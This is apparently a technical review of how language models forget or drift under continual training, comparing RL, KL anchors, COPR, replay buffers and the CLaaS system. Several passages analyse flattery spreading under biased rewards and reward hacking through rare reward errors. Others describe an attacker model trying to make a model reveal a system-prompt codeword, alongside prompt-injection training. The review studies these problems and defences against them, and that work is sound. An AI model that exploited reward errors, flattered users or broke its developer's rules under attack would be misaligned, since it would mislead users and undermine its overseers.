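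A model trained with reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point because it learns from its own outputs. If the model samples answers from its current policy and keeps only the correct ones, the result is the policy closest to the current one that is always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to this policy when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, under assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet. They also tested whether learning from incorrect answers could explain the reduced forgetting instead. On the chemistry task, a language model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO, while a method that compared correct and incorrect answers from other models forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

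"Perfect" here means perfect according to the reward. If users reward flattery, the same mechanism leads to the flattering policy closest to the original, which keeps the original's abilities in maths and Portuguese.

### Why a second study found a weaker link

Chen and colleagues also found that models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on following instructions, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight Llama's score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points without lowering its average on the other tasks. On a separate test of conversation, the model's win rate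 against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO.

GRPO forgot roughly as little without the KL penalty as with it, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler policy-gradient method also forgot little in most cases, although it learned less. Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty.

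They then checked how well the divergence predicts forgetting. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, the correlation was 0.52. Squaring it gives about 0.27, far below the R² of 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues reported for language models.

Mixing tasks probably explains much of the gap. On Countdown, GRPO moved the smallest Llama by a divergence of 70.6 without any loss of other skills. Supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge moved the same model by only 48.4 but lost 28.9 points on other skills. The same divergence evidently goes with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks, perhaps because longer answers accumulate more divergence. Within each task, the correlation between divergence and forgetting, calculated from the published figures, is 0.75 for instructions, 0.90 for general knowledge and 0.90 for Countdown.

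Each of those correlations rests on six points. The two GRPO points in each set have low divergence and little forgetting, so they could produce a high correlation even if divergence did not matter among the other four. Chen and colleagues also trained two supervised variants, one on answers from a larger model and one on the original model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons between them, the variant that diverged more forgot less. Some of this may be noise, since the team estimated each divergence from 100 examples. But divergence seems to separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning better than it ranks supervised runs. A developer could use it as a warning sign within one task, but a threshold that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

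The two studies' explanations of forgetting are closer than their numbers suggest. Training on on-policy data keeps the policy close to the starting model, and staying close seems to limit forgetting. Only the digit experiment separates the effect of closeness from that of on-policy data, because its best supervised run stayed close without learning from its own fresh outputs. Neither study included that test on a language model, where the perfect policy closest to the starting model is much harder to calculate.

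Supervised training on the original model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, even though those answers were on-policy when training began. When Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. Making several passes over one batch of a deployed agent's approved replies is closer to the first method. Shorter rounds of collecting feedback and training should help, as long as each round contains enough feedback to learn from.

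Fresh data do not always help. In a simulation with simple probability curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study algorithms that keep collecting data while training partly on outputs from older versions of the model, as agents with experience replay do. Both teams used rewards that a program could check, not ratings from users.

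### Rewarding small movements, and preparing for later ones

A model trained with reinforcement learning can still forget a good deal over a long series of tasks. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught a 2-billion-parameter model to recognise 200 kinds of image in ten stages, with five labelled examples of each kind. By the end, accuracy on earlier stages had dropped from its best level by an average of 20.0 points with GRPO and 39.8 with supervised fine-tuning.

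They noticed that equally correct answers could differ greatly in how far they departed from the previous stage's model. GRPO gives such answers the same credit, so they added a bonus for staying close:

total reward = task reward + 0.5 · exp(−20 · D)

D is the average of ln(π_new / π_previous) over the tokens of an answer, or zero if that average is negative. An answer with D = 0 gets the full bonus of 0.5, and one with D = 0.05 gets 0.18. This bonus cut forgetting from 20.0 points to 8.4. With a second change, which kept the scale of the advantages steady between stages, forgetting fell to 4.7 points and final accuracy rose from 74.7% to 85.9%. The ordinary KL penalty mattered much less, because removing it from GRPO raised forgetting from 20.0 points to 22.9.

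Forgetting also depended on which earlier model served as the anchor. It was 4.7 points when Lou and colleagues measured distance from the previous stage's model, 7.2 when they used the model from the first stage, and 9.4 when they used the original model. The previous stage's model worked best because it had learned the intermediate stages and could help preserve that knowledge. But every label in this experiment was correct, so everything the previous model had learned was worth keeping. That may not be true of a model trained on user feedback, which can be wrong.

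Safety training can also wear away. Hou and colleagues describe TRACE, a benchmark on which successive rounds of training eroded models' safety behaviour and instruction following along with their general abilities. Sabbaghi and colleagues try to prepare a model for such training in advance. Their method maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a set KL distance could have. This amounts to replacing the average reward with

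−λ · ln E[exp(−r/λ)]

which gives extra weight to bad outputs. Take one policy that always earns 0.8 and another that earns 1 on 90% of its outputs and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 it scores only 0.45, while the steady policy still scores 0.8. A later update that made the failures slightly more common would hurt the uneven policy quickly.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with GRPO and another with their own method, then fine-tuned both on code. Both copies scored 73% on a maths test before the code training. Afterwards, the GRPO copy scored 42.3% and the copy trained with their method scored 64.5%, and the two were equally good at coding. These results are for the best of seven settings of λ in their method, but all seven beat GRPO.

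The method protects a neighbourhood around one policy. A single later round of fine-tuning may stay within that neighbourhood, but thirty small rounds in succession can leave it. Sabbaghi and colleagues did not test such a series. The method also preserves whatever the first stage rewarded, so if that stage rewarded flattery, the method would make the flattery harder to remove.

### When the anchor moves every round

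The moving anchor that served Lou and colleagues best has a cost when the reward is wrong in the same way every round. Let π₀ be the original policy, and suppose that each round's training reaches the optimum. The first round gives

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The developer then makes π₁ the anchor, and the second round gives

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

After n rounds, the policy is

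πₙ ∝ π₀ · exp(n · r/β)

A single round from the original anchor with a penalty of β/n would produce the same policy. Thirty resets therefore reduce the effective penalty to a thirtieth of its stated value.

For the chatbot that began with 10% flattery, a reward advantage of 0.2 and β = 1, the shares of flattering replies are:

| Rounds | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
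| 10 | 11.9% | 45% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 86% |
| 30 | 11.9% | 98% |

With the moving anchor, each of the thirty steps moves the model by at most about 0.005 nats. The steps add up to only 0.09 nats, but the last version is 2.15 nats from the original.

The calculation assumes that flattery keeps its advantage. If users tired of it and the advantage halved every round, the shifts would add up to 0.4 instead of growing without limit, and the share would level off at 14%. Incomplete training would also slow the process. If each round achieved half of the intended shift, the chatbot would need 60 rounds to reach 98%.

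The consistency of an error matters more than its size. Over thirty rounds, a steady advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(6), or about 400. If flattery instead gained or lost 0.2 at random each round, the shifts would mostly cancel. The log-odds would typically move by about 1.1 in either direction, which changes the odds by a factor of about 3. A moving anchor is therefore most dangerous when the bias lasts, for example when users who like warm replies are more likely to leave a rating.

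A fixed anchor prevents this accumulation only while the reward stays the same. If a new reward model raised the advantage of flattery from 0.2 to 2, the fixed anchor would also allow a share of 45%.

### When users' needs really change

A fixed anchor also limits useful changes. Suppose the replies that start at 10% are explanations of a new tax rule, which most users now need, rather than flattery. With the same advantage and β = 1, their share also stays at 11.9%, however many rounds of feedback favor them. The developer could let their share reach 90% by lowering β to about 0.046. But flattery that started at 10% with an advantage of 0.2 would then reach 90% too, because the penalty is the same for both.

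One compromise is to reset the anchor less often. If the developer reset it every ten rounds, flattery would be at 17% after thirty rounds instead of 98%. Between resets, the developer could test directly for flattery and other behaviour that ratings might encourage, and keep the old anchor if the new version did worse. With fewer resets, the tax explanations would also spread slowly, unless the developer raised their reward or added examples of them to the anchor's training.

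A developer can also use two anchors at once, with a penalty β_f for leaving the original policy and β_m for leaving the latest one. Let s be the total shift in the logarithm of the odds of flattery since the start. Each round changes it to

s_new = (0.2 + β_m · s_old) / (β_f + β_m)

With β_f = 0.1 and β_m = 0.9, the first round is as cautious as before, and s rises towards 2, so the share of flattery approaches but never exceeds 45%. In general s settles at 0.2/β_f, which means the fixed anchor determines where the policy stops. The moving anchor affects only how fast it gets there. Using both anchors would let a developer keep updates smooth and still limit long-run drift, though someone must still choose the limit.

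### Errors that a fixed anchor lets through

Even a fixed anchor can fail if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Suppose one output in 10,000 receives 100 points more than it deserves. Raising its probability to 1% lifts the average reward by about 1 point, with a KL divergence from the anchor of only 0.036 nats. If one output in 100 million receives 10,000 undeserved points, raising its probability to one in 10,000 brings the same gain with a divergence of 0.0008 nats, so the model can exploit rarer, larger errors while moving less from the anchor.

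Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model but are no more useful. This happens because extreme errors become rare too slowly for the KL penalty to offset them. Under the same theory, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an output's true quality, loosening the penalty leads to real improvement.

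One reply is that the reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. A developer can also cap the reward. If a thumbs-up is worth +1 and a thumbs-down is worth −1, an error of 100 points is impossible. But a cap doesn't help against small, persistent errors, and the flattery example needed an advantage of only 0.2.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) object to the anchor itself in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers hope that keeping an agent close to a language model initially trained to imitate human text will stop it from doing what people would not do. But in unfamiliar situations, an imitator that reasons well about its own uncertainty cannot rule out strange behaviour, so it gives that behaviour some probability.

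Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a person starting to answer every message with "great idea". An agent that switches to this behaviour adds ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to its divergence from the imitator. After the switch, the imitator assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing, so each repetition adds almost nothing. Over 1,000 replies, the average is 0.007 nats per reply. A limit below 6.9 nats on the total for each conversation would prevent the switch, but useful changes spread over 1,000 replies could easily need more than that.

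Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes it, but they offer an experiment with a fine-tuned language model as evidence that it could matter in practice. As a remedy, they propose a more cautious anchor, which gives little probability to any action that the person being imitated might not take. This remedy is still theoretical, and it would worsen the drawback of a fixed anchor, because the person might not have written a new but useful kind of reply either.

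## Learning one set of human preferences after another

A penalty on distance from an anchor policy protects everything that policy did, good or bad. A developer who has trained a model on several sets of preferences can instead store what each set called for and hold the model to it only on the prompts that set covers. Continual Optimal Policy Regularization (COPR), which dates from 2023, does this. In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets in turn: helpful and harmless replies to questions, summaries of Reddit posts, and continuations of film reviews, with positive continuations preferred. A revised paper, also titled *COPR* (2024), kept the tasks and the model but changed the method and the test conditions.

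### From a ranking to a target

People have already ranked the replies to each prompt, and COPR turns their ranking into evenly spaced scores:

A(yⱼ) = (2j − J − 1) / J

J is the number of replies, and j is a reply's rank, counting up from the worst. With two replies, the better one scores +0.5 and the worse one −0.5.

COPR puts these scores into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the previous task's policy as the anchor. The full formula contains the number Z, which nobody can calculate because it adds up terms for every possible reply. COPR compares only the ranked replies with one another, so Z cancels:

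P*ₜ(y) = πₜ₋₁(y | x) · exp(A(y)/β) / Σ πₜ₋₁(y′ | x) · exp(A(y′)/β)

The sum runs over the ranked replies to prompt x. Suppose the previous policy gives reply A a relative probability of 70% and reply B 30%, but people preferred B. With β = 0.5, the value in the revised paper, COPR multiplies B's probability by exp(1), or 2.72, and A's by exp(−1), or 0.37. After rescaling, the target is 76% for B and 24% for A. Training then moves the model's relative probabilities towards this target by reducing the KL divergence between the two.

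Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of replies without a reward model, has no such stopping point. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply widens, so replaying an old pair widens the gap further. COPR's target stays at 76% however often it replays the pair. But COPR's scores reflect only the order of the replies, so a slightly clumsy reply and a dangerous one both score −0.5 if each lost to a single alternative.

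When a task ends, COPR stores a random sample of its prompts along with their replies and targets. During later training, it limits the model's average distance from the stored targets of each earlier task i:

KL(P_θ ‖ P*ᵢ) ≤ dᵢ

P_θ is the current model's relative probabilities. The revised paper sets the limit dᵢ to the distance at the start of training, so the model should end no further from the old targets than it began. A multiplier enforces this limit. If the distance rises from 0.05 nats at the start to 0.08, the multiplier grows and gives the old examples more weight in the loss. The original paper had no multiplier and trained on stored and new examples together.

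The limits can change from one task to the next even though the targets stay fixed. If imperfect enforcement lets the distance reach 0.06 nats by the end of one task, and the developer measures dᵢ again for the next, 0.06 nats becomes the new limit.

### Weight penalties and stored outputs

Both papers compared COPR with older safeguards against forgetting. The plainest penalises the squared change in every weight since the previous task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also takes into account how much each weight mattered:

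L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight. A high value means that a small change in the weight strongly alters the model's outputs on the old task.

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, with Fisher values F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. The new task requires the weights to add up to 4. The plain penalty is lowest if each weight rises by 1, while EWC's penalty is lowest if the first rises by 0.02 and the second by 1.98. With λ = 1, the damage to the old task estimated by EWC's formula is 5.05 for the plain solution and 0.20 for the EWC solution. This estimate is reliable only near the old weights, because the Fisher values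 change as the weights change.

Memory-aware synapses (MAS) uses a similar penalty but bases it on how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in each weight. Measuring this doesn't require correct answers, so a developer could use ordinary user requests that nobody has rated.

DER++ replays stored examples and trains the new model to reproduce both the correct answers and the old model's raw scores. The scores give more information than the correct answers alone because they also show how much probability the old model gave to the alternatives, but they preserve the old model's mistakes. COPR's targets combine the previous policy with people's rankings, so they correct some of those mistakes.

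### Final scores and forgetting

A separate automatic scorer rates the model's output on each task from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score over all three tasks after training on the last task, and the average forgetting on the first two. Every method in the original paper replayed 1% of the old data, while COPR and DPO in the revision replayed 5%. The test conditions also differ in other ways, so the scores are comparable only within each version.

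| Method | Original: final score | Original: forgetting | Revision: final score | Revision: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance penalty | 0.807 | 0.031 | 0.728 | 0.024 |
| EWC | 0.817 | 0.026 | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| MAS | 0.813 | 0.027 | 0.734 | 0.014 |
| DER++ | 0.831 | 0.019 | 0.743 | 0.018 |
| DPO with replay | 0.848 | 0.026 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.863 | −0.006 | 0.774 | 0.029 |

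COPR has the best final score in both papers, but in the revision it forgot more than any other method in the table. The published figures imply that its average score on the first two tasks fell from 0.85 just after it learned them to 0.82 at the end, while EWC's fell from 0.79 to 0.78. A developer would prefer COPR's result because its final score is higher, even though EWC forgot less.

The methods learned from different data, so the comparison does not show that COPR is the better safeguard. The weight penalties and DER++ trained only on the preferred replies, while COPR and DPO also used the rejected ones. The revised paper's test of COPR's separate parts is more informative. Without stored examples, the final score was 0.700. Plain replay raised it to 0.755, and the full method raised it to 0.774. About three quarters of the gain came from replay, and the rest from the limits and multipliers.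 Retraining with reinforcement learning on all old and new data gave an average of 0.786, so COPR came close without keeping all the old data.

The original paper's slight improvement on old tasks disappeared when Zhang and colleagues drew the scores from a bell curve instead of spacing them evenly. Forgetting rose from −0.006 to 0.021, where a negative value means improvement.

These scores also depend on automatic judges. The scorer for film reviews measures only how positive the text is, so a model can score well by praising every film. In one of the revised paper's examples, a model trained with COPR continued a review of John Huston's film *The Dead* by describing *The Dead* as his next film. GPT-4, the team's second judge, gave the continuation an average of 4.75 out of 5. The scores did not measure whether training on positive reviews also made the model's answers to questions more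 flattering.

### How much old data to keep

The revised *COPR* tested different amounts of replay and measured backward transfer, the average change in old tasks' scores since the model learned them. Backward transfer was −0.041 with 1% of the old data, −0.022 with 2%, −0.029 with the default 5% and −0.019 with 10%. Going from 1% to 2% nearly halved the loss, but going from 2% to 10% gained only 0.003, which is within the variation between runs. The results did not improve steadily with more replay, since 5% did worse than 2%. The order of the tasks mattered more than the amount of replay. With 5% of the old data, backward transfer ranged from −0.006 to −0.049 across four orders.

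An average score can hide what a small sample leaves out. The question-answering task has about 35,200 training examples, so a 1% sample contains 352. Suppose 35 of the training examples teach the model to refuse a rare kind of dangerous request. A random 1% sample has a 70% chance of containing none of them, compared with 49% for a 2% sample and 2.5% for a 10% sample. The larger buffer therefore protects this behaviour far better, although the average score barely improves. The test set would probably not reveal the loss, because only about one of its 1,000 prompts would be of this kind, and a complete failure on it would lower the score by at most 0.001.

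A developer could reserve places in the buffer for rare but important behaviour. Choosing carefully which stored examples to replay also helps. *COPA* (2026) trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It replays an example more often when the model only narrowly favours the right response. Average performance was 0.850 with this rule and 0.600 when every stored example was equally likely to be replayed. The rule cannot help with examples that the developer never stored, and in a deployed agent a narrow margin may also mean that users have changed their minds.

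### Retention without old data, and newer methods

Some developers cannot keep old data, either for privacy reasons or because another company trained the original model. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adapts PPO to this case by giving each output two weights. One controls how much the model learns from the output's reward, and the other controls how strongly training keeps the output's probability close to its previous value.

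If the model often produces an output that scores well, CPPO raises both the learning weight and the retention weight. If the model often produces an output that scores badly, or rarely produces one that scores well, CPPO raises the learning weight and lowers the retention weight, because the output's probability should change. CPPO lowers both weights for a rare output with a low score, which it treats as noise. The scheme depends on accurate rewards. If a chatbot often flatters users and the reward model scores flattery highly, CPPO will both reinforce the flattery and protect it from later change.

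The test used summaries of Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other subjects. The reward model was also trained on the two groups in turn, and it forgot too. Its accuracy at picking the summary people preferred in the first group fell from 74.4% to 69.7% after it learned the second. With the MAS penalty, accuracy fell only to 72.0%, and accuracy on the new subjects was almost the same as without it (74.8% against 75.0%). A reward model that is repeatedly updated in deployment also needs to be checked for forgetting, because one that has forgotten an old preference can train it out of the policy.

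Later methods mostly refine how to store old preferences and hold a model to them. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the KL divergence with squared differences between log-probabilities. This counts every ranked reply equally, whereas the KL divergence gives little weight to a reply that the model rarely produces, even if people like it best. Each stored example also needs only a few extra numbers for its old targets. *LifeAlign* (2025) compresses representations of past preferences into a long-term memory. *φ-DPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, anchors the model at each stage to the one from the previous stage.

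More fundamentally, researchers no longer expect forgetting to follow one pattern. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two preferences in turn, in both orders and without replay. They measured the margin by which the trained model favoured the preferred reply more than the original model did. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% after training on helpfulness, while the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% in the opposite order. On another safety dataset, where harmlessness was much easier to learn, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9 after training on helpfulness.

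The earlier preference seems to have eroded through indirect changes in the weights rather than conflict between the two objectives, because the later updates ran almost at right angles to the direction that mattered for it. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the average margin can stay stable while some pairs of replies lose margin and others gain it, so a release check should examine individual examples as well as averages. The researchers used the latest model as the anchor for each training stage but always measured change from the original model, which can also reveal slow drift.

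### When old preferences should change

Preventing forgetting helps only if the old preferences are still right. CPPO's introduction gives the example of COVID-19, where government policy and public opinion changed between the first cases and herd immunity. An agent that kept giving its early advice would score well on tests of forgetting, but its outdated advice would serve users poorly.

COPR would resist such a change. Suppose reply B in the earlier example is pandemic advice that has gone out of date, and users now prefer A. The stored target still assigns 76% to B. As new feedback moves the model towards A, its distance from that target grows. This raises the multiplier, so the safeguard resists more strongly the more decisively users change their minds. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the tasks had little in common and every stored ranking was still valid when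 the model was tested on it.

CPPO can in principle drop outdated preferences, because it retains outputs less strongly when the current reward model gives them low scores. But its derivation assumes that the reward model scores outputs for old prompts much as it did before, and the MAS penalty helps keep those scores stable. If the reward model doesn't learn the change in opinion, the policy won't learn it either.

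The developer could ask people to rank a sample of stored prompts again in every round, and then replace the targets that no longer fit. This takes more work than random replay, and the developer also has to settle who decides which targets to replace, because ideas of desirable behaviour change and are sometimes contested (*Beyond Static Models*, 2026). A replay buffer, like a fixed anchor, slows both useful changes and flattery. The developer can deliberately keep the old targets for rules that should hold whatever users prefer, such as refusing to help with weapons.

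### A stream without boundaries

All of these experiments give the training program the boundaries between tasks. COPR needs these boundaries to calculate a target for each task and to set each task's own limit and multiplier. A deployed chatbot may receive questions, requests for summaries and film reviews within the same minute. Its developer could treat each deployment round as a task, but by the end of a year of daily rounds, the developer would have to enforce 364 earlier limits, many covering the same kinds of request.

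Some methods look for boundaries themselves. One of these, TFCL, is included in both COPR papers and recalculates the importance of each weight when the training loss levels off. Its forgetting score was 0.021 in both papers, better than that of the plain distance penalty, but its final scores were well below COPR's. TFCL still needs the loss to level off from time to time, which might never clearly happen if users' requests change gradually.

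According to Hou and colleagues, classical continual learning assumes that a model acquires its abilities in a dedicated stage before deployment, from data collected beforehand or supplied from outside. The COPR experiments fit that description. The model's behavior could not affect the feedback it received later, so the experiments cannot show whether it would learn to game its feedback.

The original COPR paper includes an experiment with less human supervision. The model learned from human rankings in six domains and then ranked the replies in six others itself. After a third group of domains, its average score was 0.902, compared with 0.897 when people had supplied all the rankings. The average fell to 0.887 when two of the groups lacked human rankings. This is limited evidence that a model can safely learn from its own rankings for long, because the replies came from an existing dataset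 and the scorer had learned from the same human preferences.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model can also become worse at learning even if it remembers everything. Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks, including thousands that required telling two kinds of image apart. Under standard training, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small share of the least-used units preserved their ability to learn.

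Three tasks are far too few to reveal such a decline. The usual forgetting measures would miss it even in a longer test, because they track only scores on old tasks. A developer could detect it by training the latest version and a copy of the original model on the same new data. If the original learns more, the accumulated updates have probably made further learning harder.

Earlier training can also hinder later learning in a short sequence of tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn. An agent with a replay buffer kept its old skills as long as enough old examples remained in the buffer. But when the sequence began with parallel parking, the agents later did worse at diagonal and perpendicular parking than agents trained on those tasks alone. The attempt to learn parallel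 parking may have left a bias that interfered with later learning.

Replay protects old behaviour, but it cannot guarantee that a model will keep learning when each round of training continues from the previous round's weights. Suhr and Artzi avoided this problem in CerealBar by training every new follower from fresh weights. For a language model, the equivalent would be to restart each round from the original pretrained weights.

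## Replay buffers in agents that train while they serve

In the experiments above, replay mostly reused old examples so that new training would not overwrite old skills. A deployed agent can also store its interactions so that it can train on each one several times and learn more from it. This is useful because the agent gets only one attempt at each request, since a customer won't repeat a conversation eight times to let GRPO compare the replies. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains this way and tested how old the stored data can get before the extra training does harm.

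### The loop and its buffer

In CLaaS (continual learning as a service), a server runs the model, answers requests and stores each exchange and its reward in a buffer. Meanwhile, a process on another GPU draws random batches from the buffer, updates the model and passes the new weights to the server, which loads them without stopping. In the experiment, an update took 5 to 10 seconds and a multi-turn scenario took 30 to 60 seconds, so training did not delay replies. Updates go into use without a release check.

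Loading new weights this often is practical because CLaaS trains only a small set of added weights. The technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction:

W_new = W + s · B · A

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scale. The rank, which is the inner dimension B and A share, was 32. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The developer can recover the original model by removing the correction. But LoRA doesn't cap how far behaviour can move, because the entries of B and A can grow.

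Three settings control the buffer: minimum fill, maximum size and maximum age. Training waits until the buffer holds at least 32 examples. Once it holds 512, each new example replaces the oldest. Age is measured in model updates, so with a limit of 25, an example leaves the buffer once the model has been updated more than 25 times since producing it.

### Self-distillation

Fallah and colleagues compared PPO, REINFORCE++ and self-distillation, three training methods that need only one attempt per request. REINFORCE++ is a simpler policy gradient method than PPO and uses normalised rewards as advantages. Self-distillation was the most successful. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* for tasks where feedback comes as text.

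A reward of zero marks a whole reply as bad without locating the mistake. Self-distillation locates it by using the model in two roles. As the student, the model answers a request. As the teacher, it receives the same request together with the feedback and computes how probable each token of the student's reply now looks. It doesn't write a new reply. The advantage of each token is

A = ln( π_teacher(token | request, feedback) / π_student(token | request) )

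where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gave the "+ 1" that causes the mistake a probability of 80%, and the teacher gives it 10%. Its advantage is ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.1. A token to which both give 95% has an advantage of zero, so training leaves it alone.

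The teacher acts as an anchor that slowly follows the student, which makes training more stable. In CLaaS, each update moved the teacher's weights 1% of the way towards the student's. If the student's weights then stopped changing, the teacher's would cover about 39% of the gap in 50 updates.

Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Hübotter and colleagues reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming problems with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO. The advantage of self-distillation grew with model size, probably because larger models make better use of feedback in the prompt. The method can only teach what the model works out after seeing the feedback, and if the feedback is wrong, the teacher (the model with the feedback in its prompt) will usually follow it.

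### A hundred scenarios with an adapting attacker

The CLaaS experiment used Qwen3-8B and the IH-Challenge benchmark. In each scenario, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) sets several rules, such as never revealing a codeword. A second model plays a user who tries to make Qwen3-8B break one of them. This attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and was told after each whether it had worked. The untrained Qwen3-8B resisted 54.3% of single-attempt attacks but only 27.2% of three-attempt ones.

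Fallah and colleagues drew 100 scenarios and divided them into five blocks of 20. They trained the model on the blocks in order and tested it on all five after each block. They ran this nine times, three times for each of three orderings of the data. For comparison, another version kept its weights fixed and received feedback from earlier attacks in its prompt. All figures are percentages, except forgetting, which is in percentage points.

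| Method | Success on blocks not yet seen | Final success on all blocks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 | – |
| Examples in the prompt only | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

By the end, the model had trained on every scenario in the final test, although the attacker's messages could differ. The score on unseen blocks is therefore a better measure of how well the training generalizes to new requests, and self-distillation also has a large lead on that score.

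Part of that lead may come from the wording of the feedback. After each failure, the teacher's prompt included a statement that the user's message had been an attack and that system instructions take absolute priority, while PPO and REINFORCE++ received only a 0. Self-distillation thus learned from a hand-written description of the desired behaviour, which ordinary users would rarely supply.

The forgetting scores are weaker evidence. A block's best score can come from the final test, so forgetting can't be negative, and chance variation alone makes it positive. Even the version with fixed weights scored 8.9, because of chance and changes in its prompt. PPO and self-distillation differ by 1.2 points, and each score has an uncertainty of 1.2. All five blocks also contain the same kind of task. Fallah and colleagues did not test whether the model could still do mathematics or write code, or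 whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests.

In CLaaS, a Python program checked each reply against the rules and gave a reward of 1 or 0, so the experiment didn't include raters who were swayed by flattery, raters who made mistakes, or users who gave no feedback. The run was also too short to fill the replay buffer, since 100 scenarios with three attempts each yield at most 300 exchanges. CLaaS shows that an agent can learn quickly from a small stream of reliable rewards, but it provides no evidence about drift under human feedback.

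### How old the data can get

Since the buffer could not fill up, the age limit accounted for most of the data removed. A block produced at most 60 exchanges. With 60 examples in the buffer and batches of 32, an example would appear in about 13 of the next 25 updates, or 27 of the next 50. Fallah and colleagues varied the age limit and measured final success.

| Maximum age in updates | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
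|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 31.2% | 35.8% | 43.9% | collapsed |
| Self-distillation | 45.3% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 75.2% |

Reuse clearly helped both methods. With REINFORCE++, however, training became unstable somewhere between 25 and 50 updates.

The importance weights of old replies explain how this can happen. For REINFORCE++, CLaaS gave each reply a single weight, the product of the new-to-old probability ratios of all its tokens, so small changes per token compound. If each token of a 300-token reply has become 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20. If each has become 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.05.

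A batch with such uneven weights contains less information than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 31 of the 32 replies in a batch have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 16.5. The effective sample size is 1,024/280, or 3.7, so the batch is about as informative as four equally weighted replies. The reply with the weight of 16.5 makes up 52% of the total, and if its reward was a fluke, the model takes a large step in a random direction.

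Capping the weights limits the size of that step but introduces a bias. CLaaS capped them at 2, which would cut the share of the heavily weighted reply from 52% to 11%. That reply had a large weight because the current model is much more likely to produce it than the earlier model was, so the capped update gives too little weight to replies that have become more likely. With a higher age limit, more replies reach the cap and the bias grows.

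Fallah and colleagues blame the collapse on this growing mismatch but did not publish the weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a 7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. When the data were ten steps old, the effective sample size collapsed and a few replies dominated the updates. The KL divergence between the model in training and the one producing the data then rose sharply, and accuracy fell abruptly. This happened even with the best capping and clipping method tested. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that importance weighting worked on a smaller model until the effective sample size fell below half the batch, after which the capped weights biased the update.

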